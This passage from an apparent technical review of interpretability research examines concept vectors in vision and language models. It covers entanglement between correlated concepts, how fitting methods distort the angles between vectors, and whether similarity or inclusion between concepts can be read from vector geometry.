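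They tested this on photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, including beards and neckties, which often occur together in pictures of men. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and average detection accuracy fell only slightly. A moderate penalty improved it a little, while a very large one reduced it drastically. The effect varied between concepts, with detection improving most for "pale skin" and worsening most for "young".

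The adjusted vectors were also better for steering. When Erogullari and colleagues edited photographs with the ordinary "necktie" vector, the edits also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the adjusted vector added the tie with much less change to anything else. These are selected examples, but a second experiment measured the side effects. They trained a blond-hair classifier on pictures in which a printed timestamp appeared far more often with blond people, and a white box often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier slightly more accurate on pictures with timestamps but clearly less accurate on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the classifier did well on both kinds of picture.

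Two vectors at right angles can still be entangled under Nicolson and colleagues' definition. Suppose that making an object red shifts the activations by (1, 0) and making it a triangle shifts them by (0.6, 0.8), so the network's representations of the two concepts overlap. If the analyst rotates both vectors apart equally until they are perpendicular, the vector for "red" becomes about (0.95, −0.32).

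| Vector for "red" | Response to adding red | Response to adding a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Perpendicular to the adjusted "triangle" vector, (0.95, −0.32) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Perpendicular to the triangle shift itself, (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |

The adjustment halves the response to triangles. The last vector eliminates it, but is a poorer choice for steering because it points about 37 degrees away from the change that red makes.

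### What forced separation can erase

A more basic objection is that the overlap between vectors may reflect a real relation between the concepts. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) argues that independent concepts should have perpendicular vectors. If the vectors for "car" and "red" were less than 90 degrees apart, some activations would count as red merely because they counted as a car. But this argument does not extend to positively correlated concepts, where one may be part of the other. For example, a picture of a car door may rightly count as a picture of a car.

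Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strong for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They propose grouping related concepts and removing correlation only between groups. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023), which adds a similar penalty during training, assumes that all concepts should be perpendicular to one another, but acknowledges that partial separation might sometimes be better. It also reports that duplicating some or all of the concepts did not reduce accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that the penalty has left related concepts together.

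The objection matters less for steering than for describing the network. A timestamp and a white box are separate things, and someone who wants to remove one has good reason to leave the other alone. But beards and moustaches are both facial hair, and if the network represents what they have in common, perpendicular vectors cannot both contain all of it. The right angle between them is then a result of the penalty, not a finding about the network. An analyst studying how concepts are related should measure the vectors before separating them.

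### Controlling for the other concepts

Another approach accepts that the concepts are correlated and accounts for it statistically. *ConceptBasis* estimates all the directions in one regression on the labels for every concept, so the direction for "airplane" reflects what airplanes add when "sky" stays the same. (It also trains the directions towards right angles, so the previous objection applies to it as well.)

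Rane and colleagues make a similar correction to importance scores. Their method, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the correct answer. When several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one with the largest weight. It also reports how much of the variation no concept explains.

In the experiment with skin lesions, ICON gave the unused microscope artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every level of correlation. When Rane and colleagues trained networks on images where the artifact did indicate melanoma, its share at the output rose to 43% as the association became stronger. They also analysed a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the predictions mainly to the person's sex, while a linear probe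 also attributed them to several health measures. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop supports ICON's explanation independently of ICON's own calculations.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for shared variation is a choice, because the data cannot show which of two correlated concepts the variation belongs to. The rule reduces false alarms, but it could also make ICON miss a concept that the network uses. If a network used both sex and income, and they were strongly correlated, ICON might attribute most of income's contribution to sex. ICON also assumes that the activations represent concepts linearly, and it can control only for labelled concepts.

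### Changing the input

The most direct way to find out whether a concept matters is to change it in the picture and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

*effect = average output when the concept is put in − average output when it is taken out*

This differs from comparing existing pictures with and without the concept, because those pictures usually differ in other ways too.

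In the first experiment, networks were trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and recolouring each bar gave the true effect of colour on a network's output. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, a network with enough training data still learned to ignore colour. The true effect was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. Results for other mixtures show the same problem.

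| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Effect estimated with a generator | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of colour. But a TCAV score does not measure the size of an effect, so a score of 0.96 is compatible with a true effect of 0.39 or 0.04. The cases where the true effect is 0 are much stronger evidence against TCAV, because its score should then be close to chance.

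The same test would show whether the Elements network used red. An analyst could recolour the striped triangles and check whether the class score changed.

Real photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces pictures with or without a chosen concept. They used it in two ways. The first version generated both pictures in each pair from scratch, and the second generated a counterpart to a real picture. For the bars, the first version was accurate, as the table shows, but the second estimated an effect of 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. For blond hair in photographs of faces, the second version was usually closer to the reference value. However, that value was itself an estimate, made with the second version's procedure and a different generator, so the comparison favours the second version. In most real applications the true effect is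 unknown, so researchers can't check which version is more accurate.

A generator meant to change one concept can also change others that usually appear with it. If bicycles and cars usually appear together in its training data, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the measured effect of bicycles then includes the effect of cars. Goyal and colleagues recommend checking that the measured effect is large for a concept that must matter, such as the class itself, and close to zero for an irrelevant label assigned at random. Passing both checks does not prove that the generator changes only one concept.

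## Reading similarity from the angles between concept vectors

An analyst who has vectors for several concepts can calculate the cosine similarity of every pair and put the results in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per concept. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. The vectors came from six linear probes at a middle layer of a small language model, OLMo-2 1B.

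| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

Clustering uses the matrix to sort the concepts into groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with every concept on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Here it joins loyalty and authority first, then adds liberty, which has a cosine of 0.32 with both. Care and fairness form a second group, and sanctity joins the first group. Another common method, k-means, sorts the vectors into a number of groups the analyst chooses in advance.

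Clusters of concept vectors show how the model relates the concepts only if three assumptions hold: new examples or a new training run would give much the same vectors, the angles come from the model and not from the fitting method, and a small angle means the concepts are related in meaning. Clustering can't test these assumptions, because it produces groups from any set of vectors, even random ones.

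### Whether the neighbours stay the same

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) tests whether image models give consistent relations between concepts. It compares two sets of vectors by listing each concept's nearest neighbours in both sets and calculating the share that appears on both lists. For example, if the nearest neighbours of "grey wings" are grey tail, grey back and grey head in one set, and grey tail, grey back and black bill in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The paper averages this overlap over all the concepts and uses the average in four measures.

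| Measure | What they compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Vectors from training runs with different random seeds | High overlap |
| Robustness | Vectors before and after adding noise to the pictures and flipping 1% of the concept labels | High overlap |
| Responsiveness | Vectors from the real data and from random pixels with random labels | Low overlap |
| Faithfulness | Neighbours according to the vectors and neighbours according to the concepts' effects on the predicted class | High overlap |

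They applied the measures to TCAV's vectors and to concept embedding models, which extend concept bottleneck models by learning a vector for each concept instead of a single number. As a reference, they used vectors built from the concept labels. Each of these vectors lists which training pictures contain the concept, so two concepts are close if they usually occur in the same pictures.

The simplest dataset was coloured MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. The nearest neighbour of a digit should therefore be its colour. TCAV's vectors paired every digit with its colour, while concept embedding models scored 87% ± 19%. TCAV's perfect score is weak evidence because the pictures of the digit 2, for example, are exactly the pictures in its colour. TCAV therefore trains both classifiers on the same labels and should get nearly the same vector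 twice, whatever the network has learned.

The other datasets were harder. They covered 112 attributes of birds, 13 findings on chest X-rays, and simple shapes that vary in size, position and orientation (dSprites). On birds and dSprites, the vectors from both methods had low stability and robustness. When Raman and colleagues clustered the bird attributes using the labels, related attributes appeared side by side, but clustering with the vectors from TCAV and the concept embedding models gave no recognizable order. The result for birds is more worrying than the one for dSprites, where concepts are only weakly correlated and so may have no clear neighbours to find. Even the labels scored below 0.5 for robustness and faithfulness on dSprites.

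Raman and colleagues also showed that relations between concepts can help when an expert corrects some of the concept predictions. Their method fills in each remaining concept by averaging the corrected values of the concepts most similar to it. If the expert confirms grey wings and a grey body, for example, the method infers a grey tail. Using similarities computed from the labels made the bird classifier more accurate when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts, but using similarities from TCAV or concept embedding vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10%. This task suits label-based similarities because it depends on which concepts occur together, which is all the labels measure. Labels would be a poor guide to similarity in meaning, since brown hair and black hair are similar but rarely occur together.

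Having few examples can make concept vectors unstable. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 pairs of sentences for each moral foundation. Vectors fitted to random resamples of these pairs had an average cosine of about 0.74 to 0.80 with the original vectors in the early layers, and mostly above 0.80 in the later ones. Such noise makes concepts look less related than they are. If each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, and the errors are unrelated, two concepts with a true cosine of 0.5 will appear to have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

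Replacing the examples can have a much larger effect. In a larger model of the same family, Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-of-means vectors from the original sentences and from a separately written set of moral scenarios. The two vectors for each foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Vectors for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 within the first set and at least 0.42 within the second. The vector for "care" was therefore typically closer to other foundations in its own set than to "care" in the other set. The second set had only five scenarios per foundation, so noise must explain some of this, but each vector probably also reflects how its examples were written.

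Vectors computed from much larger samples seem more reliable. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of Anthropic's study of emotion vectors on Gemma 2 27B, using 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Near-synonyms had the highest cosine similarities, such as 0.987 for "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 for "joyful" and "happy". Emotions also kept an average of 9.76 of their ten nearest neighbours across a band of eight layers.

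The clusters were less stable than the neighbour lists. Hollowell ran k-means from 50 random starting points to sort the same vectors into ten families. Two runs agreed at an average of 0.686 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. "Infatuated" was one of the emotions that moved most between families, because it had only one strong neighbour, "aroused". The families in Gemma agreed with those reported for Claude at an average of 0.660, so the two models' families differed only slightly more than those from two runs on the same vectors. Cosines and neighbour lists are therefore better evidence of similarity than cluster boundaries.

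A single vector also averages over contexts that may affect concepts differently. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and then into prompts about, for example, the feelings that a word evokes. Changing the prompt moved each word's activations in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. But words that moved in similar ways in one model tended to do so in others, consistently enough that Hu and colleagues could predict the shifts of new words in one model from similarities in another. Relations between concepts may therefore hold even where no single vector describes a concept well.

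### How the fitting method changes the angle

Even perfectly stable vectors can have misleading angles. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared concept vectors from trained classifiers with vectors computed as a difference of means. A classifier's vector only has to separate the examples, so it can include activations that the concept doesn't change.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Concept A raises the first by 1, and concept B raises the second by 1. Unrelated features of the pictures add noise with a variance of 1 to each activation, and the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.8. The analyst compares pictures of each concept with pictures that have neither. Given enough pictures, the differences in mean activation are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, which are at right angles.

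A classifier for A can do better than rely on the first activation alone. The second activation contains no information about A, but it shows much of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second activation from the first leaves the shift of 1 intact and cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to

*1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36*

If the noise is normally distributed, no other linear combination separates the pictures better, so the optimal classifier for A has the vector (1, −0.8). (In general, the optimal vector is the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix multiplied by the difference of means.) The optimal vector for B is (−0.8, 1), and the cosine of the two is

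*(−0.8 − 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.8²) ≈ −0.98*

This is an angle of about 167 degrees. An analyst who looked only at the classifiers would conclude that the network represents A and B as opposites, although each concept shifts its own activation and has no effect on the other concept's activation. For a noise correlation of *r*, the cosine is −2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*²).

| Correlation of the noise | Cosine of the differences of means | Cosine of the optimal classifiers |
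|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.98 |

With negatively correlated noise, two unrelated concepts have almost identical vectors. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because most classifiers penalize large weights, and a strong penalty pulls the vector towards the difference of means.

Pahde and colleagues proved that correlated noise tilts the vectors of two common types of classifier in this way. They then tested real networks on pairs of pictures that differed in a single concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, the brightness of an X-ray, or one body part of a computer-generated bird. The change in activations within each pair gave the concept's true direction. In one image-classification network, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the trained classifiers' vectors were, at all 13 layers tested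 and for all three datasets. But the trained classifiers were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

The method used to compute the concept vector also affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that wrongly relied on timestamps, then retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp vector. When every test picture had a timestamp, one network's accuracy rose from 28% to 69% with the difference of means, but only to 36% with a support vector machine. Another network reached 71% with the difference of means and 68% with a support vector machine.

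Difference of means is therefore the better choice for measuring angles. But it cancels noise only if the noise is unrelated to the concept, so it doesn't prevent entanglement like that of "red" with "triangle" in the Elements experiments.

The angle also depends on the relative scale of the activations. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the first activation were ten times larger, they would become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. The network's output would stay the same if the weights applied to that activation were divided by ten.

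Using the same comparison examples for different concepts can matter even more, and may explain the similar vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels. Suppose the average activations for concept A, concept B and a shared comparison set are three vectors of equal length at right angles, *a*, *b* and *n*. The concept vectors *a − n* and *b − n* then have a cosine of 0.5, only because the analyst subtracted the same *n* from both. Reblitz-Richardson found an effect of this size with six largely unrelated concepts (sentiment; register, such as formal or informal; grammaticality; tense; number; and topic). The average cosine was 0.53 when all six shared one pool of neutral sentences, and 0.013 when each example had its own matched counterpart.

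Hollowell instead subtracted the average over all 171 emotions, which removed what they have in common. A high cosine therefore means that two emotions differ from the average emotion in similar ways, so cosines from the two studies are not comparable.

### Whether a small angle means a related meaning

The moral foundations had an average cosine of 0.26 in the matrix at the start of this section. Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The same design gave 0.013 for the six non-moral concepts. The probes for those concepts all reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer, so their low cosines don't come from a failure to detect the concepts. The difference is good evidence that the moral vectors share a component that the matching did not remove.

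It is less clear that the shared component is morality. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having tested for this. The non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, also have little in common, so the comparison can't show whether six related non-moral concepts, such as six sports, would have as high an average cosine as the moral foundations.

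Moral Foundations Theory makes a more specific prediction. It groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together because they bind people into groups. In the matrix, the average cosine is about 0.265 within these groups and 0.260 between them. Reblitz-Richardson compared this split with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten possible splits, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted split ranked fourth at best, with p-values from 0.40 to 0.80 across the layers. The test gives the theory no support, but it is too weak to rule out a small effect.

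Care and sanctity clustered together most consistently, at 10 of the 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people in one case and of sacred things in the other. But their cosine in the matrix is 0.23, which is below average, so there is little evidence for this explanation.

Reblitz-Richardson also looked at dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one that pits care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 dilemmas and its own probe. If the model represented the care-authority dilemmas as a mixture of care and authority, their vector would lie in the plane containing the vectors for those two foundations.

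On average, the plane spanned by a dilemma's two foundation vectors accounted for 11.8% of the dilemma vector's squared length, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations not involved in the dilemma. The 11.8% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.34 between the dilemma vector and the closest combination of its two foundation vectors. These figures use the layer with the best result for each pair. Averaged over all layers, the shares were 9.1% and 3.9%. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for those that didn't.

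The dilemma vectors therefore partly reflect their two foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as evidence that the model represents the conflict itself, but a large remainder could have other causes. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs, so its vector contains a lot of noise. The dilemmas were also short narratives, while the sentences for single foundations were plain statements.

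Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared the angles between concept vectors with human judgments. They computed 32 vectors for scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposites, and used a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on the same scales. In models from two families, the cosine between two vectors was a good predictor of how strongly people's ratings on the two scales were correlated.

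People may rate the same things as beautiful and soft without thinking that the words mean similar things, so correlated ratings don't necessarily show similar meanings. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the vectors in a small model and more than 33% in a large one, compared with about 9% if the vectors were perpendicular. The main dimension ran from good to bad. Two scales can therefore have a high cosine largely because both run from good to bad.

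Emotion vectors show a similar pattern. In Gemma, the main dimension of variation correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and some of this structure was already present in the model's word embeddings before its first layer. The second dimension correlated at 0.67 with arousal, which separates excited emotions from calm ones. This result was fragile, and the typical correlation fell to 0.43 when Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that emotions form a V in two smaller models, with neutral emotions at the point and positive and negative ones along the arms, similar to the layout of human ratings. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) computed vectors for six emotions from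 pictures and also found that agreement with people was stronger and steadier for pleasantness than for arousal.

Hollowell also tested whether pairs of emotion vectors with a high cosine are active at the same places in ordinary text. Across about 830,000 tokens, they tended to be, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.907. Much of this agreement is automatic, because two vectors that point in almost the same direction must give almost the same readings on any text.

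Steering is a better test, because the outcome depends on how the model uses the change. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked models which end of a scale they associated more with a word, after adding the vector for a different scale to that word's activations. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, could make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scales was higher. They were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, but so was the effect on the intended scale. The link between cosine and side effects is the best evidence that the angles describe something the models use, rather than just a product of the fitting method. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show whether one concept includes the other.

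## Whether concept vectors show that one concept includes another

The cosine similarity between the vectors for "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order, so it can't show which concept includes the other. Other information in the vectors might show it.

### What the symmetry argument rules out

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The cosine similarity of two vectors does not depend on their order.
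2. "Every A is a B" can be true while "every B is an A" is false.
3. A rule that looks only at the cosine must give the same answer for both statements, so it gets one of them wrong whenever inclusion holds in only one direction.

The conclusion is certain, but it applies only to rules that use just the angle between two vectors, and vectors also have lengths. If two pairs of vectors have the same lengths and the same angle, a rotation or reflection turns one pair into the other, so nothing else distinguishes them unless particular axes have a meaning. Evidence of which concept includes the other has to come from the lengths or from something outside the pair, such as other concepts, individual examples or a fixed list of attributes.

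A complete similarity matrix can hint at which of two concepts is more general. For example, "animal" may be moderately close to "dog", "sparrow" and "trout", while "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "trout". This suggests that "animal" is more general than "dog", but a vague or very common concept could show the same pattern.

The vectors' lengths allow a more exact test. Suppose the vector for a category is *p* = (1, 0) and the vector for one of its subcategories is *c* = (1, 1). The difference *c − p* is (0, 1), which is at right angles to *p*, so *c* consists of all of *p* plus something new. The reverse is not true, because *p − c* is (0, −1), which is not at right angles to *c*.

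| | *p · (c − p)* | *c · (p − c)* |
|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 0 | −1 |
| Both vectors scaled to length 1 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

If *p · (c − p)* is zero, *c · (p − c)* equals −|*c − p*|², which is negative unless the two vectors are identical. Two different vectors can therefore pass the test in only one order, and when they do, the included concept has the longer vector. TCAV scales every CAV to length 1, so the test gives the same result in both orders, as the second row shows.

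### A right-angle test for categories of words

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived this test from how adding a concept vector should change a language model's output. The model's last step takes the dot product of the final activations with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. Adding a good vector for "animal" to the activations should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat", or between mammals and birds. The odds between two words stay the same only if their vectors have the same dot product with the added vector. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and all other words must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

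Park and colleagues then choose the length of the "animal" vector *p* so that its dot product with each animal word's vector equals |*p*|². If the "mammal" vector *c* is an average of mammal word vectors, then *p* is at right angles to *c − p*, because every mammal word is also an animal word, so *p · c* = |*p*|² and *p · (c − p)* = 0. Park and colleagues prove this without averages, using a version of the dot product under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They approximate this version by whitening the word vectors.

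They tested the theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used the language model Gemma 2B, and got similar results for nouns in Llama 3 8B. When they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, the remaining words' dot products with that vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were close to zero. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average and changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by an average of only −0.06. But the change between mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between individual mammals and reptiles often shifted considerably.

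The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was also close to zero, as predicted. It was far from zero when Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random category. Without whitening, the vectors were no longer at right angles.

### How much the word lists contribute

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an online forum post, objected that such right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added theoretical arguments.

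One of Park and colleagues' controls supports part of this objection. They shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "Tuesday", and the right angles remained. Suppose a parent category has four words, two of which form the child category, and the four word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are. If *p* is the average of the parent's vectors and *c* is the average of the child's, then *p · p* and *p · c* are both 1/4, so *p · (c − p)* is zero whatever the words mean. The child's average is longer, with a squared length of 1/2, because it averages over fewer words.

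To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. Replying to critics on the forum LessWrong, Park cited this difference as evidence that the right angles don't arise merely because one list contains another. The difference is good evidence that mammal words share what animal words in general have in common, but weaker evidence that the vectors show which category includes the other, because the researchers already knew from WordNet which was larger and the two samples still overlapped heavily.

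Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a simpler explanation for the pattern, based on which words appear near each other in text. Words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to do so. Nava and Wyart measured how much more often pairs of words appear together than expected by chance, and found that this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. For one small hierarchy of organisms, they fitted 1.967 × *e*^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of steps.

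Older word vectors, such as those from the program word2vec, depend directly on these statistics, so the formula predicts their geometry. In a balanced hierarchy, the directions of greatest variation should separate broad branches before narrow ones, such as plants from animals before birds from fish or flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word hierarchies from WordNet. The vectors from both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did.

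They also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors generated from the formula alone. The differences between child and parent vectors were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, but not exactly so even without noise. The geometry of a hierarchy therefore doesn't require exact orthogonality.

A small example shows how distances alone can produce this result. Suppose "animal" has two subcategories, "bird" and "fish", and the formula gives each word vector a dot product of 1.967 with itself, 0.572 with a word one step away and 0.166 with a word two steps away. Let the animal category's vector be the average of all three word vectors, and the bird category's vector be that of the word "bird" alone. The cosine between the animal vector and "bird minus animal" is then −0.04, close to a right angle, while the cosine between the bird vector and "animal minus bird" is −0.72. The distances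 are the same in both directions, so the asymmetry arises because the animal word list includes "bird" but the bird list does not include "animal".

Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their experiments support this by showing that word statistics alone can produce the pattern. It is less certain that word statistics did produce it in Gemma, because the theory does not cover how such models learn and the tests left out words with several meanings.

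### Inclusion among mathematical concepts

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) computed each concept vector from its own separate set of texts, without using nested word lists. Mathematics is well suited to testing whether concept vectors show inclusion because definitions determine which concept includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but the integers form a ring that is not a field.

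Gangloff collected 201 concepts, of which 101 were structures such as groups, rings and metric spaces. The rest included proof techniques, theorems and particular objects. An inclusion graph links each structure to the ones directly more general than it, and the distance between two structures is the number of links between them, ignoring direction. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Gangloff asked it not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Each concept's vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts minus the average over all concepts.

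The study covered four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of concepts, Gangloff measured how highly texts about one concept scored on the other's vector, compared with texts about the other concept. The ratio is 1 if they score equally and 0 if they score no higher than an average text. The ratio was 0.72 to 0.85 from a structure to its direct parent and 0.52 to 0.59 for two steps up. In one model, it fell to 0.42 at three steps and 0.26 at five. The vectors therefore reflect distance in the graph quite well.

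Two further measures tested inclusion on 97 structures and 520 pairs in which one structure includes the other. Containment compares how high a structure's texts score on a concept that includes it with how high texts score for a pair at the same distance in which neither includes the other. It is the share of comparisons in which the first score is higher. Directionality is the share of pairs in which the ratio from the specific concept to the general one is higher than the ratio in the opposite direction. Both measures would be 0.5 by chance. The table gives results for one layer, with 95% intervals in brackets.

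| Source of the vectors | Directionality | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

None of these results differs reliably from chance, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a weak tendency. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio was slightly higher for structures that include the concept than for unrelated ones at the same distance (0.42 against 0.37 at three steps, and 0.26 against 0.18 at five).

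The directionality measure depends on the lengths of the vectors. Its two ratios have the same numerator, the dot product of the two concept vectors, and each denominator is roughly the squared length of one of them. If the dot product is positive, the measure therefore tests whether the more specific concept has the longer vector. Park and colleagues' theory requires this for every pair, but it was true of only slightly more than half the pairs here.

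Gangloff also tried their method of estimating vectors on 32 structures. The cosine that should be zero for a concept and its parent was −0.67 to −0.68, almost the same as the −0.70 for unrelated concepts. This doesn't contradict the WordNet results, which concern single words at a model's output rather than texts in its middle layers. The lack of overlap between the examples may also explain part of the difference.

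The last row of the table comes from vectors built without a language model. Gangloff counted the words and word pairs in the same texts, gave more weight to rare ones, and compressed the counts to 512 numbers per text. These vectors showed the same decline with distance. After Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that the word counts could predict, almost no relation to distance remained. The distances in the models' vectors could therefore reflect shared vocabulary instead of mathematical knowledge.

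Word statistics were also much better than the concept vectors at identifying which concept a text was about, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.72 to 0.79. Averaging the activations over all of a text's tokens raised the models' AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.97. The inclusion tests used only the last token, so they may understate what the activations contain.

The vectors didn't combine the way definitions do either. A monoid becomes a group when every element has an inverse, and a ring can similarly become a division ring. If "add inverses" were a fixed direction, the change from the monoid vector to the group vector would be parallel to the change from the ring vector to the division ring vector. Across 21 pairs of structures, changes that added the same requirement had an average cosine of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics.

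### Weak steering with mathematical concepts

Researchers often check a concept vector by steering with it, but this check was also inconclusive for mathematics. Gangloff added the vectors for general concepts to the activations of two of the models while they continued texts about more specific concepts. In the larger model, the activations moved towards the general concept only when the added vector was between 0.15 and 0.55 times as long as a typical activation vector. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

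Even within this range, the writing hardly changed. In the smaller model, adding the vector raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. On unrelated prompts, such as how many seconds there are in a week, the name almost never appeared. A second language model, used as a judge, detected when Gangloff inserted one sentence about the concept into a text, but it did not detect steering that moved the measured activations further than that sentence had.

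To explain the weak effect, Gangloff computed the direction that most increases the probability of each concept's name, or of the name's first token if it has several. Mathematical concept vectors were nearly at right angles to that direction, with median cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 in the two models. For 48 emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09. This small difference had a large effect on steering. Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much steering raised their probability. With an emotion vector, the emotion's name had a median rank between 20 and 60, while the names of technical mathematical concepts ranked between about 1,500 and 29,000.

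Even if steering had succeeded, it would not have shown that one concept includes the other. These experiments only pushed texts about a specific concept towards a more general one. Finding out which concept includes the other would require also pushing texts about the general concept towards the specific one and comparing the results.

### Finding the direction in statements

The models did represent which objects belong to which structures, a closely related asymmetry. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that can always be undone. In an abelian group, the order in which elements are combined makes no difference. The integers form an abelian group under addition, but *S₃*, the six ways of rearranging three things, is a non-abelian group.

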